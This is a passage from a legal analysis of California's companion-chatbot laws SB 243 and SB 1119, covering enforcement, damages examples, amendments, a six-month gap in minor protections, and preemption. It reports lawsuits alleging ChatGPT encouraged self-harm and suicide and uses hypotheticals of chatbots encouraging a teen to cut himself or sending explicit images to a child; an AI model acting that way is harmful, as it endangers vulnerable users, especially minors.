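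They also cannot sue over section 21812.5, which requires operators to notify a parent and preserve records after serious self-harm or a death. If an operator deleted a dead child's conversations, the parents would have no claim for that under Adam's Law. The California State Senate lists "parental notice" among the duties that families can enforce, but they can enforce only the notice required under the crisis protocol.

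Section 21816 does not address claims when the child has died. In California, a dead person's claims generally pass to the estate, and parents can often sue for their own loss under the wrongful death statute. In that suit, they could use a violation of SB 1119 as evidence that the operator was negligent.

### What prosecutors can do

SB 1119 lets the Attorney General, district attorneys, and some county and city attorneys sue over any violation of the chapter, whereas SB 243 does not give any public official the job of enforcing it. They do not have to show harm, but they can collect penalties only for negligent or intentional violations. An operator that missed a notice despite taking proper care would owe no penalty.

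The penalties can be very large because they increase with the number of children. If the operator in the $60 example were negligent toward all 10,000 children, the maximum would be $50 million. A court could order much less, since the law sets only upper limits.

The number of "affected" children is less clear when an operator skips an audit. The operator might argue that the missing audit affected no particular child, while a prosecutor might argue that it affected every child who used the chatbot.

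Penalties go to the office that brought the case, or to a state enforcement fund if the Attorney General brought it. This gives local prosecutors money for these cases and a reason to bring them. Under section 21816, the Attorney General is the only prosecutor who can seek an injunction, which is odd because a family with a valid claim can seek one too. A district attorney could probably seek an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law instead, because SB 1119 blocks only private claims under that law.

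### Ten missed notices

Suppose that an operator fails ten times, during long conversations, to remind a 12-year-old that a chatbot is not human, and that each missed reminder is a separate violation. SB 243 requires these reminders every three hours when the operator knows the user is a minor, and SB 1119 requires them as periodic AI notices.

In the first version of the example, the child cannot prove any harm. In the second, she comes to believe the chatbot is a real person, and the missed notices cause her serious distress, which a court values at $6,000.

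| | No provable harm | Serious distress worth $6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Child's damages under SB 243 | Probably $0, but $10,000 if a missed notice is itself an injury in fact | $10,000 |
| Child's damages under SB 1119 | $0 | $6,000 |
| Maximum penalty under SB 1119 if the operator was negligent | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Maximum penalty under SB 1119 if the violations were intentional | $150,000 | $150,000 |

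The child receives none of the penalty. SB 243's minimum matters only when it exceeds the actual damages, so if her distress were worth $40,000, she would recover $40,000 under either law. Losing the minimum therefore hurts children with modest injuries more than children with severe ones.

The results also depend on how a court counts violations, which neither law specifies. If a court counted all ten missed notices as one violation, SB 243's minimum would fall to $1,000, and SB 1119's maximum penalties would fall to $5,000 and $15,000.

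SB 243 makes it easy to calculate how many notices were due, since 30 hours of continuous chatting requires ten. SB 1119 requires notices only "periodically", so a prosecutor might struggle to prove that an operator missed ten rather than two.

Under either law, a plaintiff would also find it hard to prove that missed notices caused the distress, because most people already know that a chatbot is not human.

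### What a child can still claim under SB 243

Once Adam's Law deletes the minor provisions, a child can still sue under section 22605 to enforce SB 243's duties to all users. Claims that arose before the deletion raise a separate timing problem. Three of the duties to all users matter most.

A child can sue over a violation of section 22602(a) if the chatbot would have misled a reasonable person into thinking it was human and the operator gave no clear notice that it was not. The section does not require the operator to repeat the notice. In the example above, one clear notice at the start would probably have been enough, and the ten missed reminders would not matter.

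Section 22602(b) requires an operator to maintain a suicide protocol. An operator without one may violate the law each time it lets the chatbot engage with someone, so a child injured as a result of twenty such conversations might claim at least $20,000. An operator whose protocol fails once has a better defense, because the section does not expressly require the protocol to work every time.

Section 22604 requires operators to disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. If an operator never did, the family would have to connect the missing warning to an injury. For example, a mother might testify that she would have kept her son off the app if she had seen the warning.

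These claims are especially useful to children whom SB 1119 mostly leaves out, such as a 14-year-old who gets into an adults-only service by giving a false age. But none of these claims covers sexual content as such. A child who receives explicit images will have to rely on SB 1119, which applies an obscenity standard and requires actual harm, or on laws outside both chapters.

### One conversation under both laws

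Suppose a 14-year-old tells a chatbot that he wants to cut himself. The operator allows children to use the chatbot but has no crisis protocol. The chatbot encourages him and does not refer him to a crisis service. He injures himself, and his treatment costs $12,000.

He could sue under SB 243 because the operator lacked the protocol required by section 22602(b). He could also sue under SB 1119 because the operator lacked the protocol for children required by section 21812(d)(1) and took no reasonable measures to prevent the encouragement, as section 21812(d)(5) requires. Sections 22606 and 21817 make each law's remedies cumulative, so suing under one law does not prevent him from suing under the other.

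He would recover the $12,000 only once, along with compensation for his pain and distress, because courts generally do not let a person recover twice for the same loss. A prosecutor could separately seek up to $10,000 for two negligent violations of SB 1119. Neither law reduces the penalty to account for the damages, and TechNet raised this as part of its complaint about overlap.

If the cut were small and needed no treatment, he might recover more under SB 243. He would still have a physical injury, so he could claim at least $1,000. Under SB 1119, he would receive only what a court thought the injury was worth.

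### How families' remedies shrank

The June version of SB 1119 allowed punitive damages, which punish a defendant and come on top of compensation. The successive texts on CalMatters show how the legislature removed them in two steps and narrowed families' claims in other ways:

| | 25 June | 17 August | 28 August, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages for prosecutors | Yes | No | No |
| Punitive damages for families | Yes | Yes | No |
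| Harm a family must show | Actual harm | A covered harm | Actual harm, with the two thresholds |
| Duties a family can enforce | All | All | Section 21812(d)(1) to (5) |
| Each failure is "a discrete violation" | Yes | Yes | Not stated |

The final amendment, made three days before the legislature passed the bill, also added the bar on private claims under the Unfair Competition Law. Without that bar, a family that had lost $60 might have used that law to get the money back.

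Removing the clause on discrete violations helps operators argue that a court should treat repeated failures as one violation. But the final text sets a penalty "for each" violation, so a prosecutor can argue that every missed notice is a separate violation.

Business groups had pressed for changes like these. In its April letter, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill's liability structure "excessively punitive". It objected to a separate penalty for each missed notice and to letting prosecutors win punitive damages without showing harm. It also warned that the difficulty of monitoring every message might discourage companies from offering tools designed for children. TechNet predicted "duplicative, inconsistent, and abusive litigation", according to a California Legislature analysis of the June version.

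Supporters wanted strong enforcement because they thought companies had profited from children without facing consequences. The same analysis quotes the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which said such companies should "bear responsibility for the harms they cause". The group listed the private right of action, audits and incident reports among the bill's main strengths.

The Chamber's concern about missed notices was reasonable. If a software bug dropped one notice for each of 100,000 children, the June version would have allowed up to $500 million in penalties for negligence, plus punitive damages. The final law still allows the $500 million. The late changes restricted families' lawsuits more than the penalties that worried the Chamber, even though families already had to prove harm under the June version.

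A better argument for the thresholds is that they keep courts from filling up with small claims over compliments and late reminders, while still letting a child with a serious injury sue. The weakness is that enforcement against small harms to many children now depends on prosecutors, who have limited time and may prefer other cases.

Families can still seek punitive damages outside SB 1119, because Section 21817 leaves them free to sue over wrongs such as negligence or defective products. California's Civil Code allows punitive damages in those suits if there is clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Parents might meet that standard if they could show that a company knew its chatbot was encouraging children to kill themselves and deliberately did nothing.

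Adam Raine's parents supported the bill in its final form. In the State Senate's press release, they called it "a serious and much needed step forward".

### Lawsuits and official action so far

It is unclear whether anyone has relied on section 22605 in court yet, but people have continued to sue chatbot companies in California. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a San Francisco suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* describes a Canadian mother's suit against OpenAI in a California state court over her daughter's suicide. Law360's summaries of the suits do not mention SB 243.

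Some plaintiffs cannot use SB 243 because the events in their cases happened before it took effect on 1 January 2026. Adam Raine, for example, died in April 2025. For a death or a severe injury, an ordinary claim for negligence or a defective product may also be worth far more than $1,000 per violation. SB 243 could still help in such a case, because an operator without a suicide protocol would find it harder to argue that it had been careful.

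Public officials who want to enforce SB 243 have to use another law, most likely the Unfair Competition Law, which lets prosecutors seek up to $2,500 for each violation.

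## When the old duties end and the new ones begin

SB 1119 deletes SB 243's three provisions on minors on 1 January 2027, but most of the rules that replace them start on 1 July 2027. Read literally, the act leaves six months in which an operator owes a child neither the old duties nor the new ones, even if it knows the child's age.

### The calendar

A California statute becomes law on its effective date, but people may not have to obey it until a later operative date. Under Article IV, section 8(c) of the state constitution, an ordinary statute from a regular session takes effect on the first 1 January after a 90-day wait, which gives opponents time to collect signatures for a referendum. Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026, so the wait ends on 9 December and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. SB 1119 is not an urgency statute, which would take effect immediately but need a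 two-thirds vote in each house.

SB 1119 delays the new duties section by section. In the text on GovBuddy, sections 21812, 21812.5 and 21813 each end with a sentence making that section operative on 1 July 2027. Section 1 of the act, which restates section 22602 without subdivision (c), has no such sentence. Under Government Code section 9605, words omitted by an amendment are repealed at the time of the amendment, so the minor provisions end on 1 January.

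A few duties start later still:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2028 | Operators must have tested their safety features with children and parents; the Attorney General must have a complaint system |
| 1 January 2029 | First audits are due for chatbots already on the market |
| 1 January 2032 | The audit exemption for operators with less than $500 million in revenue ends |

Eichen and Leong also give January as the month the law takes effect and July as the start of most new obligations. It is unclear whether any lawyer, official or legislator has publicly noted the gap between the repeal and the replacement, disputed it or planned to close it. The gap is inferred from the text, and no court has tested that reading.

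### Whether the legislature meant to leave a gap

The gap was probably an accident. Senate staff said the deletion removed "overlapping provisions", but the old provisions will not overlap with the new ones until July. Padilla wrote in the same analysis, on CalMatters, that "it is vital we build upon" his earlier safeguards, and suspending three of them for six months does not fit that aim.

The amendment of 17 August created the problem by deleting the minor provisions. Until then, starting the new rules in July would not have taken any existing protections away from children. The same amendment added a general duty on unreasonable risks, which might have applied from January and filled part of the gap, because the bill's digest did not clearly give it the July deadline of the other safety duties. But the legislature removed that duty on 28 August.

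A family could ask a court to treat the missing date as a drafting mistake and enforce the minor provisions until July, but the court would probably follow the literal text. California courts sometimes depart from the literal text to avoid an absurd result. But the drafters wrote a July date into three other sections, which suggests they omitted it here on purpose. A court would also hesitate to hold an operator liable under a subdivision that is no longer in the code.

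SB 300, which would have kept the minor provisions, died when the session ended on 30 November, but the legislature can still act in the new session, which opens on 7 December. Under the state constitution, neither house may act on a new bill until the 31st day after its introduction unless three-quarters of its members agree, so a fix before January is unlikely. The fix would also have to be an urgency bill, because an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until 2028. An urgency bill needs a two-thirds vote in each house. SB 1119 passed both houses with far more than that, so a fix may have enough support.

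### What protects a child between January and July

The table shows what an operator that admits children owes a 14-year-old whose age it knows.

| | Until 31 December 2026 | 1 January to 30 June 2027 | From 1 July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI disclosure | Always | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | Always, with periodic repeats |
| Breaks | A reminder every three hours | No duty | Usage reminders and default time limits |
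| Sexual content | Measures against explicit images and against urging her to have sex | No specific duty in either chapter | Measures against obscene matter, sexual abuse material and romance |
| Suicide and self-harm | The protocol for every user | The same | The same, plus the protocol for children |
| Warning that chatbots may not suit some minors | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Three of SB 243's duties to all users therefore continue through the gap: the notice in section 22602(a), the suicide protocol in section 22602(b) and the warning in section 22604. Section 22605 still lets an injured child sue over violations of these duties and claim at least $1,000 for each. Families' right to sue under Adam's Law does not cover conduct before July, because it applies only to the duties in section 21812(d), which start then.

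The most serious loss is the rule on sexual content. For six months, neither chapter would specifically require an operator to stop its chatbot from sending explicit images to a child. It would still be a crime in California to knowingly send "harmful matter" to a minor, and a family could still sue for negligence. But a company might argue that it did not know what its chatbot would generate, and the family would have to prove harm.

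The minor provisions also end on the day the age signals begin, which is unfortunate because the signals would have extended those provisions to many children whose ages operators do not know today. The immediate loss is limited, since operating systems have until July to ask for an age on devices set up before 2027.

Most large operators will probably leave their existing protections running, since switching off a children's filter for six months would look bad in a later lawsuit. The risk that protections will be dropped is greater with small companion apps that sell sexual role-play and that added protections for minors only because SB 243 required them.

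### Choosing to protect everyone before the protections start

Section 21811 is not delayed, so from 1 January an operator must either determine its users' ages or give every user the protections meant for children. From the same day, public prosecutors can seek penalties for violations, because section 21816 is not delayed either.

An operator that determines its users' ages will learn which of them are children, but Adam's Law will require almost nothing more of it until July. If it excludes children, it must check ages starting in January, but it does not have to publish a description of its method until section 21812(b) becomes operative.

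It is harder to say what an operator must do if it chooses to protect everyone. Section 21811(b) tells it to apply "the protections afforded to children" under sections 21812(d) and 21813, but those sections are not operative until July. There are two ways to read this:

- The sections afford children no protections before July, so the operator has nothing to apply. Any operator could then avoid age checks for six months by choosing this option and doing nothing.
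- Section 21811(b) borrows the content of those sections and makes it binding from January. The operator would then have to give every user, including adults, the children's safeguards six months before a competitor that checks ages has to give them to children.

A court would probably prefer the first reading, which fits the word "afforded" and the July date better but leaves section 21811 with little effect until then. The second reading gives the section more effect before then but penalizes the operators that chose the more protective option.

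A cautious app operator could avoid the question by using the age signal until July. A website operator would have to use SB 976's standard instead. If it chose to protect everyone and guessed wrong about the start date, a prosecutor would struggle to show that the mistake was negligent, because the text is so unclear.

### Claims over violations in 2026

Suppose that in October 2026 a chatbot sends explicit images to a girl the operator knows is 14. The operator has taken no measures to prevent this, and her family sues under section 22605 in November. The family may lose the claim on 1 January 2027.

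In *Governing Board v. Mann* (1977), the California Supreme Court applied an old rule that repealing a statute ends any lawsuit based only on that statute, unless the right to recover has vested or the legislature includes a saving clause to preserve existing claims. That right generally vests only with a final judgment, after any appeals. SB 1119 has no saving clause, so filing a claim before the repeal would not be enough to preserve it. Few if any claims under SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, could reach a final judgment within a year.

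The family would have three main replies. The first is that SB 1119 repeals the duty but leaves the right to sue in section 22605, which covers "a violation of this chapter", and the operator violated the chapter as it stood in October. That argument has some force, but the operator's liability depends on the repealed duty, so a court could well apply the repeal rule anyway.

The second reply is that SB 1119 re-enacts the old duties in a new place. When the legislature repeals a provision and re-enacts it in substance at the same time, California courts treat the old law as continuing, and existing claims survive (*In re Dapper*, 1969). How well this works depends on the provision:

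- The AI disclosure has the best chance, because section 21812(d)(4) requires much the same notice.
- The break reminder has a weaker case, because its replacement has no three-hour interval.
- The rule on sexual content is the weakest, since SB 1119 uses a different legal standard and drops the clause on telling a minor to have sex.

The six-month gap weakens the argument for all three, because the rule on re-enactment is based on the law continuing without interruption. A family could respond that the legislature enacted the repeal and the replacement in one act, with one effective date, and only postponed the replacement's operation. A court might accept this for the AI disclosure.

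Third, section 21817 probably does not work as a saving clause, though the family might point to it. It provides that the new chapter does not relieve an operator of duties or remedies under other law, but the deletion is in a separate part of the act.

Other claims are more likely to survive. Section 9605 treats the unchanged parts of an amended section as having been in force all along, so a child can still sue over a 2026 violation of section 22602(a) or (b). SB 1119 does not change section 22604. The repeal rule also does not end claims for negligence or a defective product, because they do not depend on SB 243. But the family could not use Adam's Law itself, because California courts presume that new duties do not apply to past conduct.

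If the legislature passes a bill to close the gap, it could add a saving clause for these claims too.

### Challenges to SB 1119

It is unclear whether anyone had sued to block SB 1119 by early December 2026. NetChoice has challenged a different California law requiring mental health warnings on social media. The group argues that the state cannot force services to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*.

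A chatbot company could make the same argument against the notices in both chapters. The argument would be weak against the AI notice, which states a fact about the product, but stronger against section 22604's warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, because the warning is partly a judgment.

Companies may challenge section 21811 first, since it applies from January. They might wait to challenge the duties that start in July, because the Ninth Circuit found NetChoice's challenge to SB 976's age checks premature when those checks had not yet begun. But they could argue that they must spend money on compliance well before July. If a court suspended section 21812 before then, the gap would probably last as long as the court's order.

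### Federal law and section 21818

Forlini (2026) reported in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that the law could set a national standard for chatbot rules. Congress could prevent that by overriding state chatbot laws. It is unclear whether any bill before Congress in December 2026 would override SB 1119.

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a legislative proposal that would override many of those laws but spare otherwise lawful state laws on child safety. The order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, and its exception for child safety does not bind Congress or limit the task force. If Congress adopted the exception, Adam's Law would have a good chance of surviving. The rest of SB 243 would be at greater risk because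 its duties protect adults as well.

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act may also matter. It shields online services from liability under state law for content that someone else provides, but it probably does not cover replies generated by an operator's own model. An operator whose users design the characters would have a better argument for protection, at least for the parts those users wrote.

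Under section 21818, Adam's Law does not require an operator to violate federal law. For example, section 21812.5 requires an operator to keep certain records of a child's conversations for at least three years. If the federal children's privacy rules required the operator to delete a 12-year-old's records at a parent's request, the operator could delete them without violating Adam's Law.

Section 21818 would not excuse an operator merely because a federal law was more lenient. If Congress required break reminders every four hours, for example, an operator could send them more often and obey both laws. If Congress overrode state chatbot laws altogether, the federal statute would displace SB 1119 even without section 21818.
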